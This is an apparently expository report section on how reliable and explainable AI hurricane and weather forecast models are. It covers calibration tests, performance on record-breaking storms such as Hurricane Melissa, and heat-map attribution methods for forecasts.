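A county that received one such forecast a year, each for a different storm, would need 81 years. A model that runs every six hours might give the same town about a 30 per cent chance eight times in two days, but if all eight forecasts concern the same event, they count as one case because there is only one outcome to check. Neighbouring counties add little as well. If the outcomes in five counties have a correlation of 0.8, they provide as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent cases.

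Serious faults can also go unnoticed for decades. In the earlier example, the members' winds averaged 52 knots when they should have averaged 57, so a true chance of 24 per cent came out as 11.5 per cent. An auditor would need about 60 independent cases to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that error at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The only way to get such numbers is to pool storms from different coasts and oceans, which assumes that a 30 per cent forecast means the same thing in all of them. That assumption may not hold, because storm records are most dependable in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. In the review file published with Alet and colleagues' paper, a referee asked whether a model might wrongly apply what it learned from the data-rich Atlantic to the Indian Ocean. Alet and colleagues replied that the atmospheric data are equally good everywhere and that their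 model did better than its rivals in every basin. Their maps show no clear link between the size of the improvement and the ocean or the distance from land. This is good evidence about accuracy, but a model can have smaller errors everywhere and still be overconfident in one basin.

Bayesian statistics offers a compromise between pooling the records of all basins and relying on one basin's small record. Suppose events forecast at 30 per cent happen 30 per cent of the time worldwide, but have happened nine times out of 20 (45 per cent) in the Gulf. If basins typically differ from the world average by 5 points, the best estimate for the Gulf is about 33 per cent. If they typically differ by 15 points, it is about 40 per cent. Pooling all the records assumes that basins don't differ at all.

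### The tests of WeatherNext Cyclones

Alet and colleagues tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. For each test year, they retrained it on data up to the end of the previous year, so the training data did not include the storms it was forecasting. They resampled whole storms when testing whether differences in accuracy were significant, to allow for repeated forecasts of the same storm. For the probabilities, they used a method that allows for correlation over time.

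The reliability diagrams cover forecasts three, five, seven and ten days ahead, for the storm's track and for winds of at least 34, 50 and 64 knots. WeatherNext Cyclones' track probabilities were more reliable than those of GenCast and of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and its wind probabilities were more reliable than the physics-based ensemble's. The physics-based ensemble is an undemanding baseline for hurricane-force wind, because global models tend to make storms too weak.

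The evidence on the spread of storm positions is less clear. One referee noticed that the first manuscript described the model's calibration as similar to the European ensemble's, then implied in the next sentence that it was better. Alet and colleagues reworded the passage.

They report that the model often gives fewer false alarms for rapid intensification than leading operational models while catching the same share of events. This shows that it separates dangerous cases from safe ones, a skill called resolution, but a model can do that well even if its probabilities are all too low. The test also covers only the first 24 hours of each forecast, which is too short for a county that needs 36 hours to evacuate. A smaller version of the model, meant for users with less computing power, spreads its members too widely early in the forecast, which makes its probabilities of rapid intensification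 less reliable.

A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) compares Google DeepMind's newer global model with WeatherNext 2, which uses the FGN design. The newer model is modestly better at predicting how far a storm's winds extend. But its ensemble members vary too little in the extent of 34- and 50-knot winds, and this problem is worse than in WeatherNext 2. They also generally vary too little in storm strength.

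*Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* (2026) examined another AI ensemble, using forecasts from the summer of 2023 with 7,424 members each. The ratio of spread to error for storm tracks was about 0.9, which is slightly overconfident, although for most lead times the confidence interval included 1. Thousands of members could not narrow that interval much, because the uncertainty came from the small number of storms, which limits all such tests. If the spread really is too narrow, a forecast chance of 30 per cent would still mean about 30 per cent, but a forecast chance of 1 per cent would mean nearly 2 per cent.

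### Better tracks, but winds that are too weak

Independent assessment has lagged behind the models. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues wrote in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* that nobody had yet properly assessed the global AI models in depth. Chalumeau and colleagues, from the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, have since done much of that assessment for hurricanes.

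The tests covered 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. The 2025 test compared FGN, the operational version of GenCast and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with 49 members each. Forecasts started about 12 hours before the first wind report for each storm and ran for 15 days.

The researchers scored the tracks by blurring each ensemble's storm positions into a smooth probability map and reading off the value at the storm's real position. They counted a storm only if at least ten members of every model included it at five or more forecast times, which left 41 of the 53 storms. FGN beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90 per cent of these. Based on the average gap in score, FGN typically gave the real position about two and a half times as much probability as the physics-based ensemble did. Its lead over GenCast was smaller, with a better score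 on 61 per cent of storms.

The wind forecasts were less trustworthy. For FGN and GenCast, the rank histograms of wind speed were U-shaped at intermediate ranges, and also for the strongest wind at each place over the whole forecast. The members tended to be too alike, so the real wind fell outside their range too often. It was above every member more often than below every member, so the forecast winds also tended to be too weak. The physics-based ensemble had dome-shaped histograms because its members differed too much. At long ranges all three histograms were nearly flat, but most of the storms had faded by then.

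A model's accuracy in forecasting a storm's track is weak evidence that its wind probabilities are reliable. Ensemble members that put a storm in the wrong place also tended to get its strength wrong, but the correlation was only moderate, between 0.38 and 0.50 for the two AI models in 2025.

The *Nature* paper reports more favourable reliability results, but the two groups tested different outputs. Chalumeau and colleagues compared winds from FGN's 28-km grid with ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere on a similar grid. Alet and colleagues compared the separate storm outputs of WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from storm records, with those records. A probability that an agency calculates from the gridded wind maps could therefore be too low even if the one from the storm outputs is sound. An auditor should ask which probability the official saw.

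### Why a physics-based ensemble came out ahead in TCBench

AI track forecasts did less well in *TCBench* (2026), a set of standard tests by Gomez, McGraw and colleagues. Chalumeau and colleagues report that GEFS, the American physics-based ensemble, had a better CRPS for track than the AI ensembles in these tests, which used storms from 2023 and forecasts one to five days ahead.

GEFS is probably no harder to beat than the European ensemble. Alet and colleagues found that GEFS had slightly larger track errors in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2023 and 2024.

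The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A has a root-mean-square error of 80 km but an ensemble spread of only 40 km, while model B has an error and a spread of 100 km. For bell-shaped errors along a single line, the overconfident model A has the better CRPS, 49 km against 56 km, but model B does better on the measure that Chalumeau and colleagues used, 6.0 against 6.6. Lower is better on both. If the AI models were accurate but overconfident, like model A, they would have scored better on CRPS and worse on the other measure. They scored worse on CRPS and better on the other measure, so overconfidence is not a good explanation.

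The disagreement more likely comes from differences in the models and the storms. The AI models in the 2025 test had extra training on ECMWF's operational data, and FGN is a newer design than many of the models in *TCBench*. *TCBench* also starts from storms that already exist and gives their position and strength, whereas the 2025 test began before the first wind report. Chalumeau and colleagues say these differences rule out a direct comparison. Computing both scores on the same forecasts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

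### Storms that never formed

Most of these scores leave out false alarms. For their main accuracy tests, Alet and colleagues counted a forecast only if the real storm existed at the time and every model in the comparison still predicted it. A referee objected that this favours "cautious" systems, which miss many storms but do very well on the few they predict, and asked for each model's hit rate.

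Alet and colleagues declined, partly because regional models do not run for every storm. They pointed instead to a second group of tests that includes all of a model's forecasts and storms at every stage of development, so that misses and false alarms count. The reliability diagrams are in this second group, so the objection weakens the results on track error and spread, but not the finding that the wind probabilities are more reliable than the physics-based ensemble's.

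Their reply relied mainly on a measure of economic value, which is weaker evidence about calibration. They calculate it by choosing the best probability threshold for each user after the event, so a model that gave 10 per cent whenever it should have given 30 would not score any lower.

The objection applies more strongly to Chalumeau and colleagues, who included only storms that formed and say that judging the probability of formation would require cases without a cyclone. On average, 79 per cent of FGN's ensemble members contained the storm, compared with 66 per cent for the physics-based ensemble. FGN's higher figure could reflect skill or a tendency to produce too many storms. If FGN also put a storm in 79 per cent of its members for 53 disturbances that never became storms, a forecast of 79 per cent would correspond to a real chance of 50 per cent.

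This problem matters in a case like Isaias, though an official watching a mature hurricane can largely ignore it. A county near Okaloosa with a 48-hour clearance time would have had to decide by midday on Wednesday, only hours after the storm formed, and to prepare using forecasts made before it existed.

### Do the errors combine as they should?

FGN's training score treats each place and each variable separately. A referee of the *Nature* paper argued that the model could therefore be well calibrated at every point and still combine its errors in physically wrong ways, as in the earlier example of the two counties.

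Alet and colleagues compared WeatherNext Cyclones with GenCast over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across. WeatherNext Cyclones did better in every comparison of area averages and in 99 per cent of comparisons of area maximums.

Chalumeau and colleagues provide independent evidence on one combination, wind and pressure. They took the strongest wind and the lowest pressure near the storm from each member, then ranked winds and pressures separately so that a general weakness in either would not affect the result. A correlation of −1 between the ranks would mean that stronger wind always comes with lower pressure. The correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 for ECMWF's estimate of the real atmosphere. FGN's training score does not tie wind to pressure, so the network must have learned the connection some other way.

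This counts against the referee's objection, but the test is easy. In the 2021–2023 storms, FourCastNet 3, GenCast and the physics-based ensemble all scored between −0.83 and −0.84. The calculation also mixes strong and weak storms, and a model can get the difference between them right while combining errors badly within a single forecast. A link between wind and pressure in one storm also doesn't show that the model gets the link between two counties right.

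The fault the referee described does occur in other AI ensembles. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) makes ensembles from single-forecast models by changing their trained weights at random. These ensembles were well calibrated at individual points. But for averages over the whole map ten days ahead, the ensemble made from GraphCast had 3.2 times as much spread as it should have. Each member was too high or too low by nearly the same amount everywhere, so averaging over the map did not remove the error. This ratio was lower for AIFS ENS and FourCastNet 3, which were trained to produce ensembles.

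An auditor could test the two-county problem by treating "hurricane-force wind in both counties" as a single event and drawing a reliability diagram for it. The sample would have to include many pairs of places about the same distance apart, because any one pair of counties is hit together even less often than either county is hit.

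## Do the probabilities hold for record-breaking storms?

Nobody has yet shown that the probabilities hold for the strongest hurricanes, which call for the largest evacuations. The surge zones farthest inland flood only in a severe hurricane, so the decision to evacuate them depends on the chance of a storm that the county may never have experienced.

AI weather models have few record-breaking storms to learn from. Most train on about 40 years of weather, and only five to seven hurricanes a year worldwide reach Category 5, the strongest class (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*). The training data also underestimate the strongest winds in cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues note this problem in ERA5, the ECMWF reconstruction of past weather from which most AI models learn.

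A model's failure on record-breaking storms barely changes its average score, because such storms are rare. Suppose conditions favour an extreme storm in one forecast out of 100, and the model then gives a 5 per cent chance when the true chance is 50 per cent. The error adds (0.50 − 0.05)², or about 0.20, to that forecast's expected Brier score, but only about 0.002 to the average over all 100.

### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

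Sun and colleagues tested whether a model can learn about extreme storms from weaker ones. They used the original FourCastNet, an early Nvidia model that makes single forecasts, because training it takes little computing power. They measured a storm's strength by its central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. From the training data for 1979 to 2015, they excluded every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained some networks on the full data and others on data that lacked a random quarter but kept the strong storms.

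The researchers tested 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, the threshold they used for Category 5. They trained five networks on each training set, each from a different random start, and each network made 51 forecasts from slightly different initial conditions.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from the networks trained on the full dataset showed the storm's central pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day later than it did. The forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms all showed Lee weakening at first, then staying above 980 hPa for all five days. An official who estimated the chance of a Category 5 storm by counting those forecasts would have put it at zero, and the agreement among them would have made that estimate look reliable.

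The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, the networks trained without strong storms weakened it towards the range they had learned. The networks trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as the fully trained ones, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause. The problem did not show up in the usual scores. All three versions did about equally well on global weather and weaker hurricanes, and the networks trained without strong storms still forecast tracks about as well as the fully trained ones.

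The results were better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms still forecast that Category 5 storms there would intensify, and did about as well as the fully trained networks on three of the 13 storms. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better in the Atlantic than those trained without any strong tropical storms. Training on deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help, probably because those systems draw their energy from a different process. A model may therefore have relevant training data for a hurricane that is unprecedented in a Florida county if a similar storm has struck the Philippines.

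FourCastNet is an older model that makes single forecasts, but Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way. Hassanzadeh repeated the warning in Smart Cities Dive (2026), after the team had also examined GraphCast, GenCast and Microsoft's Aurora. Retraining WeatherNext Cyclones without the strongest storms in its training data would give hurricane forecasters a direct test.

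### Opposite results for record weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. A record is any temperature or wind speed at a place that went beyond anything in ERA5 for that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Over land in 2020, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one event could break records at many neighbouring points.

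The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI forecasts have something like a soft cap near the most extreme weather in their training data.

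But a growing shortfall can appear even when a forecast is perfect. The three AI models aim to predict the average outcome. Suppose a storm's possible winds follow a bell curve with an average of 100 knots and a standard deviation of 15 knots, and a model always forecasts that average.

| Storms selected afterwards | Their average wind | Shortfall of the 100-knot forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Above 115 knots | 123 knots | 23 knots |
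| Above 130 knots | 136 knots | 36 knots |

The shortfall grows only because the researcher selected the storms by their outcome. Statisticians call a related problem the forecaster's dilemma, in which scoring only the extremes that happened rewards a forecaster who always predicts extremes. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also ran tests that count false alarms, and HRES scored better on those too.

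Two papers from October 2026 dispute their conclusion: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, and *Beyond the record*, by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues. Both point out that the AI models forecast an average, while HRES forecasts one possible outcome. An average rarely reaches an extreme, which helps explain why the AI models predicted too few records. It does not explain why HRES underestimated the records that happened by less than the AI models did. A single run is as likely to land below the average as above it, so if HRES had the same information and no bias, it should have underestimated them by just as much.

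The choice of reference data explains part of the gap. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, which provides the initial conditions for HRES's live forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored forecasts from 2020 against both datasets. For heat and cold records, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against the operational analysis. HRES predicted the strength of record winds better against both datasets, so that part of the original finding holds.

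The AI models' single forecasts may also contain more information than their underestimates of extremes suggest. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates each model's forecasts in the same way before scoring them. After this step, the AI models in most cases have more potential to predict extremes accurately than the physics-based models.

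### Tail calibration and record heat

Comparing ensembles avoids the mismatch between an average and a single outcome. It also lets an auditor check tail calibration, which is calibration for extreme values in particular. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, set two conditions for a threshold t. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the wind is at most x, and Y is the real wind, then

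$$P(Y>t)=E[1-F(t)]$$

$$\frac{F(Y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}\ \text{is uniform between 0 and 1 whenever } Y>t$$

The first condition is that extremes happen as often as forecast. If the forecast probabilities of winds above 113 knots (Category 4) add up to 40 over many cases, about 40 of those cases should exceed 113 knots. The second condition is that the extremes are as severe as forecast. For each storm that exceeds 113 knots, the auditor keeps only the part of the forecast range above that speed. The real wind should fall in the top quarter of the remaining probability a quarter of the time. A model can pass the ordinary calibration checks and still fail both conditions.

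In the record-heat study, Wessel and Spuler's team compared WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction. The forecasts covered land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead. These are the results for heat records, scored against the operational analysis:

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Records observed ÷ records forecast, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member, all lead times |
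|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| Physics-based, raw | baseline | 1.48 | 39–45% |

Both AI ensembles forecast about the right number of heat records and closely met the severity condition. The corrected physics-based ensemble missed few records partly because it forecast too many, which is another example of the forecaster's dilemma.

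Here too, the AI ensembles' lead over the physics-based one depends on the reference data. The operational analysis contained 795,818 record cases and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the two AI ensembles lost most of their lead. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the AI ensembles again did better. But about half of the station records were hotter than every AI ensemble member's forecast, perhaps because a grid smooths out local extremes.

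Wessel and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to tropical cyclones. Unlike temperature, hurricane winds don't vary smoothly from place to place or provide large samples.

The results for wind are less favourable than those for heat. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles' forecasts for land in 2022 with those of the physics-based ensemble. They used a version of CRPS that counts only the part of the error beyond the old record but includes every case, so false alarms still worsen the score. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34 per cent better than the physics-based one at the old record and 55–62 per cent better at two standard deviations beyond it. For wind two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 16 per cent better at the old record. Ten days ahead and at two standard deviations beyond the record, it scored 5 per cent worse and forecast such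 winds about five times as often as they occurred.

That is the opposite of the weak-wind bias that Chalumeau and colleagues found in cyclones, so an official cannot assume that the model always errs in the same direction. The evidence is thin, though, because only 200 wind cases were that far beyond the record, and some of them probably came from the same storm. The grid points are also up to about 165 km apart, much too far to show the core of a hurricane.

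The studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues tested single forecasts, and their finding holds up best for wind, while the October papers tested ensembles and have their strongest evidence for heat. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing AI ensembles too.

### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa became a tropical cyclone in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025. The next day, the National Hurricane Center forecast rapid intensification three to four days ahead, the first time it had explicitly done so that early, according to Lowry's *Melissa Forecast to Rapidly Strengthen into a Major Hurricane this Weekend*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *WeatherNext Spots Hurricane Melissa’s 35+ MPH Rapid Intensification* reports that Google DeepMind's model gave an 80 per cent chance of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica five days ahead, and nearly 100 per cent three days ahead.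 Melissa was still weak at the time of the five-day forecast, so it had to intensify rapidly to make landfall at that strength.

According to ECMWF, Hurricane Melissa intensified rapidly on 26 and 27 October and struck south-western Jamaica on the 28th. JBA Risk Management's *Hurricane Melissa* puts the storm's winds at 185 mph and describes its landfall as the joint strongest on record in the Atlantic.

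The forecast was a success, but it did not test whether the model can predict a storm stronger than any in its training data, because Hurricane Dorian had struck the Bahamas with equally strong winds in 2019. Melissa was extreme for Jamaica, which World Weather Attribution's *Climate change enhanced intensity of Hurricane Melissa, testing limits of adaptation* describes as "familiar with hurricanes but unaccustomed" to one so strong.

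One success is also weak evidence of calibration. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the model's 80 per cent forecasts come true 80 per cent of the time or only 50 per cent of the time. Melissa's landfall was 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely if the model is calibrated, so the auditor's confidence in its calibration should rise from 50 to about 62 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would typically take about 15 storms with such forecasts, even if the model is calibrated.

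The auditor would also need the forecasts that failed. If 80 per cent is the right figure, one in five of these forecasts should fail, but a developer is more likely to publicize a success like Melissa than a failure. Melissa alone can't show that the probabilities are right, because a model that gave every tropical depression a 100 per cent chance of becoming a Category 5 hurricane would have scored even better on that storm.

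### Training a model for extremes

Developers can try to improve tail calibration during training. In the 2025 paper that set out the two conditions, Wessel and colleagues tested three kinds of statistical model for wind speeds in the United Kingdom, from simple formulas to generative networks. With ordinary training, none was calibrated for extreme winds, not even the more flexible models.

One remedy is to give extremes more weight in the training score:

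$$\text{training loss} = \text{average CRPS} + \gamma \times \text{average CRPS above } t$$

The added term counts only errors above the threshold t, and γ sets their weight. Wessel and colleagues also tried adding a direct penalty for poor tail calibration. Such changes can make forecasts of extreme winds more reliable, but make those of ordinary winds less reliable.

This trade-off arises because the same model has to fit both ordinary and extreme winds. Suppose the real wind is within 10 knots of the forecast average 68 per cent of the time, and more than 30 knots above it 1 per cent of the time. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 knots matches the first figure but gives only 0.1 per cent for the second. Widening the standard deviation to 12.9 knots corrects the second figure but lowers the first to 56 per cent.

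Sun and colleagues point out that giving rare storms extra weight can help a model learn from those in its training set, but not from storms that are absent. They suggest adding strong synthetic storms from physics-based models, although nobody knows how well that would work.

### ECMWF's correction for weak storms

Another approach, from ECMWF, leaves its global AI model, AIFS, unchanged and corrects the storm strengths afterwards. The correction program, AIFS-TC, takes in the storm's forecast track and strength and the surrounding wind, temperature and humidity. It combines decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, with a neural network that detects patterns in maps centred on the storm. Together they estimate the error in the forecast strength, and the program adjusts the forecast by that amount.

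Maier-Gerber and colleagues trained the correction on storms from 2016 to 2024, with extra weight on rapid intensification, and tested it on storms from 2025. On average, the forecast winds were almost 29 knots too weak before correction and about 2 knots too weak after it. The average size of the error fell to about 11 knots, roughly a third of its previous size, which matched Google DeepMind's cyclone model. For rapidly intensifying storms, the error fell from about 70 knots to 23, but the corrected forecasts still underestimated some peaks.

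The correction does not yet provide tested probabilities. ECMWF built the first version on its single AI forecast and has not yet trained one on the ensemble. A prototype has also corrected ensemble members for Hurricane Fausto in July 2026, but one storm is not enough to show whether the corrected spread is right. The training data also cover only nine years of storms. The correction uses decision trees, which treat any case beyond their training range like the most extreme cases within it, so it could be too small for a record-breaking storm.

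### When a storm lies outside past experience

An official should first ask whether the storm is more extreme than any in the model's training data or only more extreme than any recorded in the county. Sun and colleagues' results suggest comparing it with similar storms from any region in the training data. Forecasters can also check the first hours of the AI forecast against aircraft and satellite measurements. If the model immediately weakens a very strong storm and forecasters see no physical reason for it, the model may be pulling its forecast back towards the range of storms it was trained on, as FourCastNet did.

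The official can also ask for the physics-based forecasts. Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds of model in parallel, because physical equations have no built-in limit at the old record. If a physics-based model predicts a much stronger storm than the AI model does, the official has reason to take the stronger forecast seriously. Agreement between the models is less informative, because both kinds usually start from similar initial conditions and can share errors. Physics-based ensembles also miss records, as the heat study found.

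Forecasters can then widen the range of outcomes. Suppose the wind speeds forecast by the AI ensemble's members follow a bell curve with an average of 100 knots and a standard deviation of 10 knots. The chance of at least 120 knots is about 2 per cent. If forecasters judge from past errors in strong storms that a standard deviation of 15 knots is more realistic, the chance rises to about 9 per cent. If the forecast winds are also likely to be too weak, forecasters need to raise the average as well.

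The adjusted probability for a record-breaking storm is a judgement, because there are too few such storms to calibrate it. An emergency manager can use it to decide whether to plan for a hurricane one category stronger than forecast, which may add another surge zone to the evacuation order. Adding that zone lengthens the clearance time, so a manager who waits for the models to agree may no longer have time to evacuate it.

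## Can anyone say why an AI model made a given forecast?

Researchers can only partly explain why an AI model made a given forecast. They can measure which parts of the starting weather the forecast depends on most, and they can check whether a forecast storm obeys the laws of physics. Nobody can yet trace how the model got from today's atmosphere to a landfall at a particular town.

### How forecasters explain a physics-based forecast

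Forecasters usually explain a hurricane's track by the steering current, the large-scale wind that carries the storm along. They explain its winds by a balance between low pressure at the centre, which draws air inwards, and the effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation, which push it outwards.

Forecasters can explain an AI forecast in the same way. WeatherNext Cyclones predicts pressure and wind for the whole globe, so a forecaster can look in its maps for the high pressure and the trough that turned Isaias north. These features explain why the storm turns in the forecast, but not why the model predicted the high in that location, or why its track lay east of the one from the European physics-based model even though both models start from ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere.

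Each term in a physics-based model's equations has a physical meaning, so developers can, for example, switch off the heat released by condensing water vapour, rerun the model and see how much weaker the storm becomes. But these models also contain approximate formulas for clouds and turbulence too small for the grid, and the parts interact in ways nobody can follow by reading the code. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) say in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that opacity is arguably typical of any sufficiently complex model, including physics-based ones.

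*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts from 11 weather institutions. It reports, for example, that the Brazilian physics-based model cools substantially as its forecast goes on, while the British and German ones warm slightly. The developers are still investigating why.

### Gradients and storm Xynthia

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. The simplest start from a gradient. A researcher picks one number from the forecast, K, and calculates how much K would change if each input x changed slightly:

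$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\partial K}{\partial x}$$

A neural network can produce all these values in one backward pass, using the same calculation developers use to train it. The result is a heat map for each variable at each height. Physics-based models need a purpose-built program, called an adjoint, to do this.

*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) examined forecasts of Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010. The researchers used an AI model called SFNO to map where changes in the starting conditions would most affect the forecast wind energy over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours ahead. The map showed a long, narrow band of moist air west of Portugal, where extra moisture would strengthen the storm. The adjoint of a physics-based model had given nearly the same pattern. When the researchers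 increased the lead time from 24 to 48 hours, the sensitive area moved west, as it should, because weather there travels east.

They then changed the initial conditions as the map indicated, by about as much as the usual uncertainty in them, and the forecast winds strengthened. Reversing the changes weakened the winds by nearly the same amount, so the map correctly described how the model responds to changes of that size.

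The map also showed that the forecast was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and the researchers knew of no physical reason for this sensitivity. They suspect that the model had learned a spurious link. Their comparison with the adjoint was by eye, because the two models use different variables, grids and starting data. It also covers only one storm, which was in SFNO's training data.

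### Contributions and Shapley values

A gradient gives the effect of a small change. An official is more likely to ask how much the moist air contributed to the forecast, and the answer depends on what the comparison is. A method called Integrated Gradients makes the comparison explicit. It starts from a baseline x′, moves in small steps to the real input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

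$$\text{contribution of input } i = (x_i - x'_i) \times \text{average of } \frac{\partial K}{\partial x_i} \text{ from } x' \text{ to } x$$

The contributions add up to the difference between the forecast from the real weather and the forecast from the baseline.

*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that draws these maps for Microsoft's Aurora model. Its baseline is a blurred version of the same day's weather, so the map shows the effect of local detail. A different baseline, such as an average July day, could produce a different map of the same forecast.

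As an example, Koprolin and colleagues asked why Aurora forecast a certain humidity about 1,500 metres above sea level over Zurich in July 2024. Warm air to the south-east raised the forecast and an area near Lyon lowered it. A second method, RISE, which hides random parts of the weather map and records how the forecast changes, highlighted similar areas. For longer forecasts, the strongest contributions came from western France and northern Spain, which matched the wind direction. The researchers caution that such visual agreement does not establish a physical mechanism.

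GeoXplain does not calculate Shapley values, which divide credit for a forecast among inputs that act together. Suppose warm water alone would raise a model's wind forecast 10 knots above a baseline and moist air alone would raise it 5, but together they raise it 40.

| Order of adding the inputs | Credit to warm water | Credit to moist air |
|---|---|---|
| Water first | 10 | 30 |
| Air first | 35 | 5 |
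| Average (Shapley value) | 22.5 | 17.5 |

An exact Shapley calculation needs a forecast for every combination of inputs. Dividing a weather map into just 20 regions gives 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million forecasts, which would take about two years at a minute each. Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) chose another method in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* because Shapley-based methods scale poorly to weather grids. Researchers can sample some combinations instead, but replacing one region's weather while keeping its neighbours' can create a physically impossible atmosphere.

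Higgs and colleagues tested several of these methods, including one based on Shapley values, on a network that imitates a three-variable chaotic system with known equations. They concluded that the methods measure different things. Two heat maps of the same forecast can therefore differ without either being wrong.

### A heat map for a predicted landfall

Suppose an AI model forecasts that a hurricane will cross the coast near Destin in 36 hours. A forecaster chooses the landfall point as K and makes a gradient map for the strength of the high pressure to the east. According to the map, raising the height of a mid-level pressure surface by 10 metres across the high would move the landfall 12 miles west. The forecaster reruns the model with that change, and the landfall moves 11 miles west. Lowering the surface by 10 metres instead moves it 13 miles east.

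| Statement | Does this evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| "The predicted landfall is sensitive to the strength of the high." | Yes, for this model and this run |
| "If the high is 10 metres stronger than we think, the model would put landfall about 11 miles further west." | Yes, because the rerun confirmed it |
| "If it is 50 metres stronger, landfall would be 60 miles further west." | Not without another rerun |
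| "Nothing else mattered." | No. A small change in something essential may have no effect on the landfall point |
| "The hurricane will come ashore near Destin." | No. A wrong forecast has a heat map too |
| "This is why the AI track lies east of the European model's." | No. If both models start from the same conditions, the difference comes from their rules |

The map does have a practical use. It can indicate where another aircraft measurement would do most to settle the forecast.

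After a storm, researchers can choose the forecast's error as K instead. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) did this for Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in 2022. It found that starting with the subtropical jet stream slightly further south would have improved the forecast, and that the error was most sensitive to sea surface temperature. This method could help a review after the storm, but officials cannot use it before an evacuation because it requires knowing where the storm went.

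### Is the explanation faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used. A heat map can look plausible without being faithful. For instance, a meteorologist will probably find a map convincing if it highlights the storm, but a method that traced strong winds without examining the model would highlight the storm too.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a failure would mean |
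|---|---|---|
| Randomization | Replaces the trained weights with random numbers and redraws the map | If the pattern survives, it does not come from what the model learned |
| Completeness | Adds up the contributions | If the total is wrong, so is the calculation |
| Masking | Hides the inputs rated most important | If the forecast barely changes, the map points to the wrong places |
| Perturbation | Changes inputs by realistic amounts and reruns the model | The map holds only for tiny changes |
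| Physical reference | Compares the map with an adjoint or known equations | The model may depend on the wrong things, even if the map is faithful |

GeoXplain's maps passed the first two tests. They lost almost all their structure when Koprolin and colleagues randomized Aurora's weights, and the contributions from Integrated Gradients added up to the expected total to within about 1 per cent in most cases. RISE was less dependable. Pairs of RISE maps of the same forecast had an average correlation of only 0.06 when each map was based on 32 random masks, and 0.68 when each was based on 1,024.

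Kasteleyn and Lucic used masking to test their maps of Europe's Great Storm of 1987. They hid the 1 per cent of points that their method rated highest over the North Atlantic region. The forecast pressure over Europe changed 3.31 times as much, in mean squared terms, as when they hid random points. The result is encouraging, but the test is not very demanding, because most random points lie far from the storm. Comparing against other points inside the storm would be a harder test.

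Researchers can disagree about what a map means even when it is faithful to the model. Kasteleyn and Lucic found a link between surface wind and the upper atmosphere in Aurora, and took it as a sign that the model had learned the storm's vertical structure. Baño-Medina and colleagues considered an upper-level link in SFNO probably spurious. The storms and models differ, so both interpretations could be right, but each depends on expert judgement.

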